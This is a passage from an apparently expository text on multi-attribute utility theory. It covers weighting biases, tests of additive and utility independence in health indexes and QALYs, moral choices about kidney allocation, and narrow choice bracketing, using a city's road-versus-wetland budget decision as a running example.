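Say that with $5 million left, 48 injuries and 300 hectares have a utility of 0.50, 60 injuries and 340 hectares have 0.45, and 60 injuries and 300 hectares have 0.30. Then 48 injuries and 340 hectares have a utility of 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.65. Adding the first two utilities without subtracting the third would give 0.95.

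Overlap between groups does not add global questions. Each group still needs two, about the best and worst combinations within it, or one if the default is the worst outcome. Braziunas and Boutilier's test case was a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. They modelled it with 13 groups, so 26 global questions would be enough. There are far more local questions, since the model has 378 numbers in all.

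### Choosing well with scales only partly known

The city may not need exact constants. Suppose all it has established is that the constant for injuries lies between 0.5 and 0.7, with the rest going to wetland. With the road scheme's 0.4 and the wetland scheme's 0.5 on their own scales, the overall gains are:

| Constant for injuries | Road scheme | Wetland scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
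| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The *maximum regret* of an option is the most one could lose by choosing it instead of the best alternative, under any utility function that fits the answers so far. The road scheme's maximum regret is 0.05, when the constant is 0.5. The wetland scheme's is 0.13, when it is 0.7. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, so the assistant should recommend the road scheme for now.

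If a possible loss of 0.05 is too much, the assistant can ask another question, such as whether the resident prefers 30 injuries and 300 hectares for certain to a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. If she does, the constant is at least 0.6 and the road scheme is better throughout the remaining range, so its maximum regret is zero. If she doesn't, the constant lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The road scheme's maximum regret is still 0.05, but the wetland scheme's drops to 0.04, so the recommendation changes. A yes-or-no question is also easier to answer than a request for an exact probability.

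*Minimax regret based elicitation* tested six strategies for choosing the next question, using simulated users of the car-rental problem and of a database of 186 apartments. In the car-rental case, maximum regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even under some strategies that asked only local questions. Only the strategies that included global questions reduced it to zero.

This is encouraging, but a city may still need to ask many cross-domain questions. The simulations started with upper and lower bounds on the anchor utilities, which gave the program some information about how the scales compared, and the simulated users answered without error. In the two-scheme example, the local scores are settled, so no further local question could reduce the regret.

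### Using money as the common measure

The two city surveys seem to offer a way to avoid the global questions. At $200,000 per injury and $50,000 per hectare, one injury is worth four hectares. At that rate, the road scheme's 12 injuries are worth 48 hectares, more than the wetland scheme's 40.

Gorman's theorem can show that this rate does not depend on money or commuting time, but it does not give the rate itself. To get the rate from the two surveys, the city has to assume that a dollar means the same thing in both, which requires the dollars to come from the same source and from a budget of the same size. The surveys must also have described the same background, unless the rates do not depend on it, and the fourth hectare must be worth as much as the first.

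Suppose the dollars in the transport survey came from the city budget and those in the parks survey from additional tax, and that residents mind losing a dollar in tax twice as much as losing one from the budget. Then $50,000 in tax is equivalent to $100,000 from the budget, and one injury is worth two hectares instead of four. The 12 injuries are worth only 24 hectares, so the city should build the wetland scheme.

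An interviewer can check the assumption without using money by asking, "Would you rather have one fewer serious injury or four more hectares of wetland, if the cost and everything else were the same?" She then varies the number of hectares until the resident has no preference. An answer close to four supports the shortcut. The budget decision depends only on whether the answer is above or below 3⅓ hectares, the rate at which the two schemes are equally good (assuming the rate is constant across both schemes). An answer of 2.5 would show that something is wrong with the shortcut, but not which survey caused the error.

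Values may also differ between domains because people think of the money as a loss in one and a gain in another. A parks survey might ask what residents would pay, while a transport survey might ask what saving would make up for an extra injury. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, reports experimental evidence that framing and loss aversion influence judgments made with trade-off methods. Sun also investigated anchoring. The standard trade-off procedure pairs the most important attribute with each of the others in turn, and this repetition may make it an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Money could become such an anchor if every department priced its own attributes in dollars.

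### Weights and the ranges behind them

*Swing weighting* is a common way of asking the global questions without gambles. The interviewer describes an outcome with both attributes at their worst levels, 60 injuries and 300 hectares, and asks which one the resident would most like to move to its best level. She chooses injuries, and the interviewer gives that change 100 points. The interviewer then asks how much the change from 300 to 400 hectares matters in comparison. If she gives it 67 points, dividing each score by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6 for injuries and 0.4 for hectares.

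These weights apply to the specific changes she considered, so they must be revised if the ranges change. Suppose the parks department redraws its scale to run from 300 to 340 hectares, because no scheme on offer would restore more. For this resident, the new range covers half the utility of the old one, so it should get about 33 points, and the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The wetland scheme now scores 1 on the parks scale, but the road scheme still leads overall, by 0.30 to 0.25. If she keeps the old weights of 0.6 and 0.4, however, the change of scale reverses the order, giving the wetland scheme 0.40 and the road scheme 0.24.

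People tend to stick to their weights when attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and measured how much people adjusted their weights, on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that the index ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. People adjusted less when they stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers derived the weights by regression.

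In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance hardly responded to the range, with an index of 0.12, while swing weights reached 0.62 and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer attributed this to how much each task makes people compare values across attributes, with more comparison making weights follow the range more closely. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, had consistent results. Direct ratios were again significantly less sensitive than swing and trade-off weights, and so were weights from the analytic hierarchy process, in which people judge the importance of criteria in pairs. So a question like "how important is wetland to you?" is a poor substitute for a comparison between stated amounts of wetland and stated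 numbers of injuries.

Swing weights reach an index of only 0.62. This often doesn't matter, but Monat constructs a case where it does. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. The cheapest car has the worst fuel economy and style of the three and performs no better than the middle one. If the price scale covers only the $200 range between these cars, the weight on price should fall to about 0.18, and the most expensive car is clearly best. At an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to about 0.51, and the cheapest car wins by 5.07 points to 4.94.

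Monat prefers to keep people's importance weights and widen the scales, so that price, for example, runs from the worst a buyer can imagine to the best. In an experiment, all 42 students and staff ranked three cars in the expected order using this method. With swing weights, six of them put the cheapest car above the middle one, which cost $100 more but was slightly better on economy and style. Those six may not have been wrong, since someone might reasonably prefer to save the $100. Monat's method also depends heavily on what people imagine. The participants' "worst" prices ranged from $22,000, which is less than any of the cars cost, to $60,000. At the same importance weight, a higher worst price makes a given price difference count for less.

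Perhaps people who ignore the stated range already have a sensible one in mind. A 1991 experiment by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, gives this some support. Participants did not respond to the range in five of the six tests, and the sixth used arbitrary scales that they could not relate to anything they knew. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over stated ranges.

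Making the ranges more prominent has not solved the problem either. Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022), in *Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*, tried a game-like interface that drew attention to the ranges in a decision about wastewater. The 174 participants learned about the objectives, but neither those who used the game nor the control group adjusted their weights enough.

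### Splitting an attribute changes its weight

Suppose the parks department replaces "hectares of wetland" with bird habitat, flood storage and walking routes, which together cover the same benefits. The three new weights should add up to the old one. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, using lists of three objectives described by three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of a list that were described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgments of whole options.

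Later experiments found the same effect. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five studies of splitting, all of which found a difference, and noted that it persisted even when researchers told participants to avoid it. They also pointed out that nobody can say which set of weights reflects a person's real opinion. Seeing "flood storage" on the list may remind a resident of a benefit that "wetland" had not brought to mind, in which case the longer list gives the better answer.

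The layout of the questionnaire can also have the opposite effect. Most real projects use hierarchical weighting, in which people first divide the weight among broad objectives and then divide each objective's share among the items in its branch. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy decisions. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they could compare, the average item in the smallest branch got more weight than the average item in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal totals regardless of how many items they contained. Listing more attributes may therefore increase a department's influence under one procedure but reduce the influence of each item on its list under another.

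The model in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* could explain both patterns. It assumes that people start from equal weights at each division and then adjust too little. The evidence for this pull towards equal weights is mixed. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) had 146 students weigh up modes of public transport. They found a stronger pull with swing weighting than with the analytic hierarchy process, even though swing weighting responds better to ranges. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of the pull in their real cases, where the broad objectives' lowest weights averaged 0.15 and their highest averaged 0.43.

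Averaging across a group can make weights look equal even when no individual weights things equally. If half the residents give injuries a weight of 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, the average is 0.5, though no resident chose a weight close to that. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against inferring individual biases from such averages. To find out whether splitting wetland into three has changed a resident's weights, the city would have to ask the same resident to weight both versions of the list.

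## Do people's preferences meet the independence conditions?

Researchers have tested the independence conditions mostly on preferences about health. In those studies, most individuals violate additive independence, but utility independence holds more often. Group averages often satisfy both conditions even when many members do not, so a health ministry may be able to use an additive formula that would not suit an individual patient.

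### Why health indexes multiply

A health index scores every state of health on a scale where perfect health is 1 and death is 0, so that analysts can compare treatments for different illnesses. Torrance, Boyle and Horwood (1982), in *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States*, built one to evaluate intensive care for newborn babies. Its four attributes are physical function, role function (self-care, school, work and play), social and emotional life, and specific health problems such as blindness. Each attribute has four to eight levels, which gives 960 possible states.

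The researchers got usable answers from 87 parents of schoolchildren in Hamilton, Ontario. Each parent imagined living to 70 in a given state and said how many years of healthy life would be equally good. An answer of 35 years gives the state a score of 0.5, and a state the parent considered worse than death gets a negative score. Some states had one of the four attributes at its worst level and the rest healthy, and another had all four at their worst.

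| Attributes at their worst level | Mean score | Loss from perfect health |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Role function | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Social and emotional life | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Health problem | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| All four | −0.39 | 1.39 |

In an additive index, the four separate losses would add up to the loss in the last row. They add up to 3.16, which would put the worst state at −2.16 instead of −0.39. No parent's answers fitted the additive form. For 79 of the 87 parents, the loss from having all the problems together was smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

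Torrance and colleagues also cite Jeffrey Krischer's 1976 study of treatments for cleft lip and palate, in which only 10% of 100 people met the conditions for additive independence. In that study, the interaction mostly ran the other way. Improving either speech or appearance was fairly satisfying, and improving both was not much better. Torrance and colleagues suggest that the parents in Hamilton were thinking of losses from good health, while Krischer's subjects were thinking of gains over the condition a child was born with. If so, the direction of the interaction depends partly on the starting point people have in mind.

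The failure of the additive form does not establish the multiplicative one, which requires utility independence. Torrance and colleagues assumed utility independence because testing it takes long interviews. When they checked the finished formula against two milder states, it predicted scores of 0.50 and 0.01, but parents had given these states average scores of 0.67 and 0.31. They could not tell whether the assumption or the measurements were at fault. Parents who read about a single severe problem may have pictured other problems along with it, although the instructions told them to imagine being otherwise as healthy as possible. That would exaggerate each separate loss, which would also make the additive form look worse than it is.

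Later indexes have kept the multiplicative form. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 has eight attributes, including vision, emotion and pain, and covers 972,000 states. The additive form requires the attributes' scaling constants to sum to 1, but Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) found a sum of 4.50 when they surveyed 774 people for the Japanese version (*Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*). For a five-attribute index, *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports sums of 2.08 and 3.16 in two groups of respondents.

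Interactions this large matter in practice. Under the Japanese formula, the worst level of pain lowers the score by 0.53 for an otherwise healthy person but by only 0.21 for someone already at the worst emotional level.

The formulas predict fairly well. In the original Canadian version, Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002) compared predicted and directly measured scores across 73 states and found an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In the Japanese comparison, Noto and colleagues found 0.74 across 53 states. They used average scores, so their result is weak evidence of whether the formula fits any particular person.

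These surveys also leave open whether health as a whole is separable from the rest of life. Interviewers for the Canadian survey told people to assume their home, income, friends and family would stay as they were. This was a sensible control, but nobody varied these conditions to see whether the answers changed. *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018) reports what 504 of the respondents said afterwards. Sixty per cent said the effect on their ability to work had been quite or very important, despite the instruction about income. An analyst who adds lost earnings to the cost of an illness may therefore count some of the harm twice.

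Half the respondents concentrated on just two of the eight attributes. Someone who does this will hardly notice a third problem, so their answers will look like a strong interaction. We can't tell from the formula whether they really care less about the third problem or just overlooked it.

### Health over a lifetime

Economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which weight each year of life by the person's health that year. To add up these years, they must assume that the value of good health in one period does not depend on health in the others.

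A person whose life has three 20-year periods faces a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first gamble, her health in the first period is good on heads and poor on tails. In the second, it is fair either way. In both gambles, her health in the middle period is good on heads and fair on tails, and her health in the last period is poor. If she is indifferent between the gambles and her preferences are additive, she must remain indifferent when her health in the middle period is changed to poor on heads and very poor on tails in both gambles. But she might then prefer the first gamble, because only it offers a chance of good health.

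Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, gave problems like this to students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 57. They varied the probability until each student was indifferent between the two gambles, then changed the health states that the gambles shared and found the point of indifference again. The median probabilities hardly changed in any of the three tests of additivity, and the researchers could reject utility independence in only one of four tests.

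Individual answers fit the conditions much less well than the medians did. Even if we allow a discrepancy of up to 0.13 for imprecision, students failed 51% of the individual tests of additivity and 32% of those of utility independence. Only 12 of the 57 students passed all three additivity tests. Their deviations went in different directions and largely cancelled out in the medians. Bleichrodt and Filko therefore support using QALYs for public spending decisions but advise against using them for an individual patient without first testing that patient's preferences.

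To gauge how much of this was noise, Bleichrodt and Filko asked two of the questions twice. The typical student's two answers differed by 0.04 on one question and 0.06 on the other, and the correlation between the first and second answers was only 0.63. The correlations between the paired questions in the additivity tests were lower still, at 0.27, 0.30 and 0.52. Even a student with perfectly additive preferences would therefore have given somewhat inconsistent answers, but Bleichrodt and Filko calculate that imprecision of about this size would almost never produce a discrepancy as large as 0.14.

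The results could also be wrong in the other direction. Students who noticed that both gambles ended with the same state may have ignored it, and so passed the test of utility independence without considering whether that state mattered. The researchers separated the paired questions to discourage this but could not rule it out. They also used only mild and moderate states, and more severe ones might interact more.

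Other experiments give a similar picture:

- Spencer and Robinson (2007), in *Tests of utility independence when health varies over time*, put standard gambles to 155 people and found that utility independence held in most cases. Bleichrodt and Filko count six passes in eight tests, but they note that the study gives no results for individuals.
- Spencer (2003), in *A test of the QALY model when health varies over time*, rejected additive independence for individuals in one test and got an equivocal result in another. Bleichrodt and Filko point out that these tests assume people maximise expected utility, so a failure might come from the way people treat probabilities.
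- Bleichrodt and Johannesson, in *The Validity of QALYs*, studied chronic illness, where health stays the same for life. They asked 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam whether attitudes to gambles on length of life depend on the state of health. Their results gave less support to utility independence than to a companion assumption, that people would give up the same fraction of their remaining years for better health however many years remain.

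### Testing separability on what people buy

Researchers can test separability from people's purchases, without a questionnaire. In 1983 the economist Hal Varian set out tests that require only prices and quantities bought. The invented household below shows the basic idea.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a ready meal | $2 | $1 |
| Price of a bag of ingredients | $1 | $2 |
| Ready meals bought | 4 | 2 |
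| Bags of ingredients bought | 2 | 4 |
| Canisters of cooking gas bought, at $1 each | 1 | 5 |

The household spent $10 on food in each month. In month 1 it could have bought the month 2 food for $8, so it apparently preferred the month 1 food. But in month 2 it could have bought the month 1 food for $8, and its choice then implies the opposite preference. No single ranking of food baskets fits both choices, so food is not separable from everything else.

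However, the household's purchases as a whole are compatible with a stable set of preferences, though not with a separate score for food. Gas makes ingredients more useful. In month 1, all of the month 2 shopping, including gas, would have cost $13, and the household spent only $11.

Passing this check would not prove separability, because the food scores would also have to fit the gas purchases within one overall ranking. The check is very easy to pass if spending rises quickly, since each new basket may have been unaffordable in every earlier month. A failure may be due to bad records. The household passed up a 20% saving each time, which is too large to be a rounding error, but if it had passed up 1%, a slightly wrong price could have created the contradiction.

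### Who should get the kidney?

Independence seems likely to fail in moral judgments, since people may think one consideration cancels or qualifies another. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asking which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list.

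Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise gave equal increases in a feature unequal weight. One of them said that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether it happens to one child or two, and so counted only whether a patient had any dependents. This participant's preferences may well be additive, because an additive value function can give 0 to a patient with no dependents and 1 to a patient with any. Keswani and colleagues say that thresholds violate additivity, but their point applies to the linear models they are criticising, in which every extra dependent adds the same amount.

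Other answers are harder to accommodate. Two participants thought that dependents mattered only if either the dependents or the patient were young, so for them the weight of one feature really did depend on another.

Some participants also ignored differences they considered small, which can rule out a value function of any kind. Suppose someone chooses the patient who has waited longer if the waits differ by more than two years, and otherwise the patient who would gain more years of life. Patient A has waited six years and would gain 10 years of life, B has waited four and would gain 15, and C has waited two and would gain 20. This person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so no set of scores for the three patients can reproduce these preferences.

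Twenty interviews can't show how common such reasoning is. Keswani and colleagues also chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had found them difficult and often changed their answers. And when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said weighing the features was closest to what they did, although none could give exact weights.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model to capture this kind of reasoning. It first transforms each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the results. Instead of assuming additivity, the researchers start from a rule that looks weaker. Under this rule, if we know how likely someone is to choose a patient over a version with one feature changed, and over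 a version with a different feature changed, we can work out how likely they are to choose the original patient over a version with both changes.

The rule is nearly as strong as additivity. The researchers combine it with three other assumptions: the order of presentation doesn't matter, the choice probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the one for A against C, and every probability between 0 and 1 can occur. They prove that each patient must then have a score that is the sum of one term per feature, and that the difference between two patients' scores determines the choice. A looser version of the rule lets selected features change how the others count, so it allows for the participants who cared only about young dependents. Neither version can represent the cycle among A, B and C, because both give each patient a score.

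Cousins and colleagues tested the looser version on the choices of 55 people in two earlier studies. It predicted 90% of choices correctly in both, compared with 90% and 89% for an ordinary additive model, which gives each feature a fixed weight. The difference was larger on artificial data from simulated decision-makers who used thresholds and similar shortcuts, where the looser version predicted 89% of choices correctly and the additive model 85%. The more elaborate model may describe people's reasoning better, but it hardly improved predictions of real people's choices.

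### When does an additive formula pick the wrong option?

Decision analysts have long known that people violate these conditions. One of their two main replies is to redefine the attributes. Torrance and colleagues recommend that each attribute contain only one idea, and that people be able to imagine it changing while the others stay the same. In the kidney case, an analyst could replace "number of dependents" with "number of young children who depend on the patient", so that a single attribute would cover the interaction between dependents and their age.

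Combining two interacting attributes into one works well if the analyst already knows about the interaction and both attributes belong to the same domain. It is less helpful if the value of a wetland depends on the number of road injuries. The combined attribute would then belong to both city departments, and neither could ask about it without the other.

The other reply is that an additive formula is usually close enough. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, say that additive models approximate others rather well as long as more of each attribute is always better, or always worse. They add that the conditions can't be rigorously tested in complex real decisions, because the test would require people to rank complicated options consistently, which is the very thing people need an analyst's help to do.

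A small calculation shows both how good the approximation can be and where it fails. Take the earlier utility function for someone who likes to have good results together:

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

and approximate it by 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂. If the options are spread evenly over all combinations of u₁ and u₂, the additive score accounts for 99.3% of the variation in true utility. An analyst who saw that figure would probably stop worrying about interactions.

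But real shortlists are not spread evenly. People discard options that are worse in every respect, and in what remains, more of one attribute tends to mean less of another. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ add up to 1 for every option on the list. The additive score is then 0.5 for all of them, while true utility runs from 0.40 at either extreme to 0.45 in the middle. The same formula now accounts for none of the variation. It can also choose wrongly:

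| Option | Additive score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| u₁ = 0.48, u₂ = 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

In this example the additive score is never below true utility and never more than 0.1 above it. So an option that leads by more than 0.1 on the additive score must be the better one, and a wrong choice loses at most 0.1 in utility. An analyst can make the same check in other cases by comparing the winner's lead with the largest possible error. To know that error, the analyst needs some idea of the size of the interaction, which takes at least one question about both attributes together.

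High predictive accuracy, like that of the additive model in the kidney studies, is reassuring only if the test choices resemble the decisions the model will be used for. Easy comparisons, in which one patient is ahead on nearly every attribute, raise the accuracy of every model.

When interactions are as large as those in the health indexes, the choice of formula can decide who gets treated. Suppose a hospital can relieve the worst level of pain either in one otherwise healthy patient or in two patients who are also at the worst emotional level. By the Japanese formula, the single patient gains 0.53 and the other two gain a total of 0.41, so the hospital should treat the single patient. Any additive index would favour treating the two, because it gives pain relief the same value in everyone. The hospital might reasonably follow the additive index, even though it fits the survey answers less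 well, because the respondents were judging health states they imagined for themselves and were not asked how to choose between patients.

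## Why do people decide one choice at a time, and when does it matter?

A resident whose values interact may still answer each question as if it were the only one. Economists call this *narrow bracketing*, which means making each choice without considering the others it combines with. Someone who brackets *broadly* compares the combined results of all the choices.

Suppose a person picks x from one set of options and y from another, and ends up with x + y. If U represents her preferences and she brackets broadly, she picks the pair with the highest U(x + y). If she brackets narrowly, she picks the x with the highest U(x) and the y with the highest U(y), each time as if the other choice gave her nothing. A broad and a narrow bracketer can therefore choose differently even if they have the same preferences.

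### Two gambles on one page

The best-known evidence comes from a 1981 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to look at two choices together before making either.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second choice | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
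| | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

The most popular combination, chosen by 73% of people, was A and D. Adding A's $240 to each outcome of D gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Subtracting C's $750 from each outcome of B gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The odds are the same, but B and C leaves a person $10 better off whether they gain or lose. Decision theorists say that B and C *dominates* A and D, and anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it. When Tversky and Kahneman combined the amounts and offered the two packages as a single choice, everyone chose B and C, as Ellis and Freeman (2020) recount in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*.

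A and D each look attractive on their own because most people are cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss. D is gamble B with $1,000 taken off every outcome. People who choose A give up $10 of expected value to avoid the gamble, and when they then choose D, they take on the same risk for no gain in expected value.

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that people who bracket narrowly can fall into the trap if adding the same sum to all of a gamble's outcomes changes their attitude to it. The trap doesn't depend on gains and losses. Suppose a person would pay up to $30 to be rid of a gamble in one range of outcomes, but only up to $10 in another. If she is offered its removal for $29 in the first range and $11 in the second, and she brackets narrowly, she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. If she had done the reverse, she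 would carry the same risk and be $18 richer. Among narrow bracketers, only those with *constant absolute risk aversion* are safe, meaning that adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes what they would pay to avoid a risk. Even a person who gives only slight weight to each gamble on its own will fall into the trap for some pair of choices, if that part of her thinking lacks constant absolute risk aversion.

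Rabin and Weizsäcker also repeated the 1981 gambles with 190 participants in a London laboratory and in a survey of the general US population. Some people made two separate choices, while others made one choice from the four combined packages. The survey used hypothetical money and also included new gambles.

| | Chose the worse package when asked separately | Chose it when shown the packages |
|---|---|---|
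| Laboratory, 1981 gambles, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Survey, 1981 gambles | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, new gambles, average cost $75 | 40% | 3% |
| Survey, new gambles, average cost $50 | 50% | 29% |

In the first three rows, hardly anyone chose the worse package once they could see it. In the last row, 29% still chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even over an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. The cause isn't bracketing, so we can't attribute every bad choice in the left-hand column to bracketing either.

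The laboratory figure of 28% is also far below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small real stakes. But it doesn't measure how many people bracket narrowly, because a narrow bracketer who likes risk will choose B and D and escape the trap. To estimate that, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers and concluded that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of the decisions. The model makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function and brackets either fully or not at all. A cruder calculation for two of the survey groups let preferences vary freely and found that broad bracketers could account for at most 33% of the choices.

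### Testing for narrow bracketing directly

Someone's answers to the 1981 gambles can rule out broad bracketing, but no pattern of answers can rule out narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that can rule out either. An invented example illustrates their idea. A shopper has $12 to spend in each of two shops and wants equal numbers of apples and oranges.

| | Apples | Oranges | Narrow shopper buys | Broad shopper buys |
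|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | $1 | $2 | 4 of each | 12 apples |
| Shop 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 of each | 12 oranges |
| Total | | | 8 of each | 12 of each |

The narrow shopper balances her basket in each shop, so she goes home with four fewer of each fruit than the broad shopper, who buys each fruit where it is cheap.

Participants in the real experiments made five decisions, each with one or two parts like these shops, and received the sum of what they chose in the parts. They divided money between risky assets in one experiment, shared money between two strangers in another, and bought fictitious goods in the third, where the researchers had fixed the cash value of every bundle. Some parts appeared in more than one decision. A narrow bracketer must make the same choice in a repeated part each time, whatever the other part is. A broad bracketer may change her choice in a part, but must choose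 the same total whenever two decisions offer the same possible totals. She must also never choose a total when she could have had more of one good and no less of the other. These tests require no assumption about how much anyone dislikes risk or inequality.

In the published version, Ellis and Freeman (2024) report that 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, depending on the experiment, so a large group fitted neither model exactly. They then assigned people to the model that described them best, counting their errors and penalizing models that permitted many patterns of choice. This classified 74% as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as in between. The 74% therefore includes many people who bracketed narrowly with some mistakes.

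The appendix to *Revealing Choice Bracketing* gives evidence from the shopping experiment that participants were not simply confused by the task. In decisions with only one part, 91% of purchases earned the highest possible payoff. The same people did worse when the payoff depended on two parts, and in these decisions those classified as narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than those classified as broad bracketers.

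Inattention explains only some of the results. In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts, and more of them did, but this had only a limited effect on how many bracketed broadly. About a quarter of the narrow bracketers in one version of the risk experiment had looked at enough information to bracket broadly. In the shopping experiment, a similar fraction had used a calculator to work out the payoff of a bundle available only by combining the two parts.

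### Fifteen more sequences

Money and fictitious fruit are unlike most of what people value. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) tested bracketing with something more tangible, a tedious job decoding letters into numbers. They recruited 929 workers online and asked how much extra pay each would want for decoding 15 more sequences. The groups differed in how much decoding they had to do anyway and in how the researchers described the work.

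| How the choice looked | Total work at stake | Average extra pay wanted |
|---|---|---|
| "15 sequences" or "30 sequences" | 15 or 30 | $2.88 |
| "0 extra" or "15 extra", with 15 required | 15 or 30 | $2.07 |
| "0 extra" or "15 extra", with none required | 0 or 15 | $2.31 |

The first two groups faced the same amount of work and pay, yet the second group accepted the extra work for 28% less. The second and third groups faced different amounts of work but saw the same options, and the difference between their answers was not statistically significant. Workers in the second group seem to have largely ignored the 15 sequences they already had to do, despite a notice about them at the top of the page.

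In a second scenario, which involved more work, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at $2.99 against $2.70. About a quarter of the answers were also inconsistent, for example accepting the work at one rate of pay but refusing it at a higher one, and the researchers left these scenarios out. Still, avoiding the mistake would have taken remarkably little thought. Workers only had to see that 15 + 15 = 30 and add $2 to the payment.

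The share of people who bracket narrowly varies across tasks. Ellis and Freeman classified between 68% and 78% of participants as narrow, depending on the experiment. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Baillon and colleagues, whose results suggest that about half of the people who disliked gambles with unknown odds bracketed narrowly. A figure like 74% therefore describes people doing particular kinds of task, and we can't assume it applies to a questionnaire about roads and wetlands.

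### When both kinds of bracketing give the same answer

Some people make the same choices whether they decide one at a time (narrow bracketing) or consider all their choices together (broad bracketing). If U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y) for all x and y, choosing the best x and the best y separately also gives the best total. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove the converse, assuming continuity and some good, such as money, that can measure the value of everything else. If narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices from every possible pair of menus, the money value of a combination must equal the sum of the money values of its parts.

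This is much stronger than the additivity that Debreu's theorem delivers. Take a worker whose preferences over pay and tasks are

U = pay in dollars − (number of tasks)² / 150

This is a sum with one term for each attribute, so her trade-offs between pay and tasks are fully separable. But doing 15 tasks is as bad for her as losing $1.50, and doing 30 is as bad as losing $6.00, so a second batch of 15 is as bad as losing $4.50. If she already has to do 15 and someone offers her $3 to do 15 more, she accepts if she brackets narrowly and refuses if she brackets broadly. Additivity across attributes allows each extra task to be worse than the last, but additivity over combined bundles does not, because both choices add to the same total number of tasks. When the two choices can supply the same goods, additivity over combined bundles requires U to be linear in every good.

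The condition is less strict if each choice affects an attribute that the other doesn't. In Fallucchi and Kaufmann's example, one choice is between work and money and another is between food and money. Narrow bracketing is then harmless if preferences are additive across the three goods and linear in money. Utility can be nonlinear in work and food because only one choice affects each.

The city's two surveys have this structure, since one trades injuries against money and the other trades wetland against money. If residents answer each survey as though the other did not exist, their separate answers are still reliable if injuries and wetland don't interact and each dollar matters as much as the last. The second condition is easy to overlook. A household might be willing to pay $60 a year for each of ten causes, including safer roads and wetland, when each department asks separately, but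 unwilling to pay $600 a year for all ten.

For independent gambles over money, the additive case is constant absolute risk aversion. Its utility function is −e^(−rX) for some positive r, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit. If X and Y are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values:

E[e^(−r(X+Y))] = E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)]

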